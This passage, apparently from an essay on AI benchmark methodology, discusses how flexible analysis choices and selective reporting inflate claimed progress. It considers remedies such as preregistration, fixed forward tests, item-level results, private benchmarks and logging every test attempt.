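An analyst who can choose among three sets of benchmarks, four starting dates, three rules for including models and two kinds of average has 72 possible analyses. If there is no real effect, between three and four of them will, on average, still pass the usual 5% test for significance. An analyst who publishes only the most striking one makes the same kind of selection as a developer who publishes the best of ten variants.

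Writing down the rules in advance limits this. Ho and colleagues, for example, could not lower their threshold for an acceleration when the result fell just short of it. But such rules are less effective for analyzing past results than for a new experiment, because the analyst has usually seen the leaderboards already. They also don't ensure that a method is sound, as the false alarms in Ho and colleagues' simulations show. When it is too late to set rules in advance, the analyst can run every reasonable version of the analysis and report how many support the conclusion.

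A stricter test is to fix the whole analysis now and apply it to models released later, whose results nobody has seen. The benchmarks have to stay fixed too. If developers choose which of them to report, or if organisers correct or retire some, the new scores will have the same faults as the old ones. The analyst would therefore need to arrange for someone to run the full set of benchmarks on every new model, so the work would no longer be purely a reanalysis of old results.

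Publishing each system's result on every problem would let analysts remove faulty problems from old scores, compare the same tasks across harnesses, and check whether a gain is confined to a subfamily of problems. The problems themselves could stay private. FrontierMath has made only 12 of its problems public, but a list of which numbered problems each model solved would reveal nothing about the content of the rest.

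Keeping a benchmark's problems secret limits direct leaks but may not keep the benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public and eight private benchmarks, though with only eight private ones they could have missed a moderate difference.

Item-level results also can't reveal attempts that a developer never published. To capture those, a benchmark's organisers would have to record every attempt as it happens, as Singh and colleagues propose for Chatbot Arena. They can do this when they run the tests themselves, but not when developers can download the benchmark and test their models privately.
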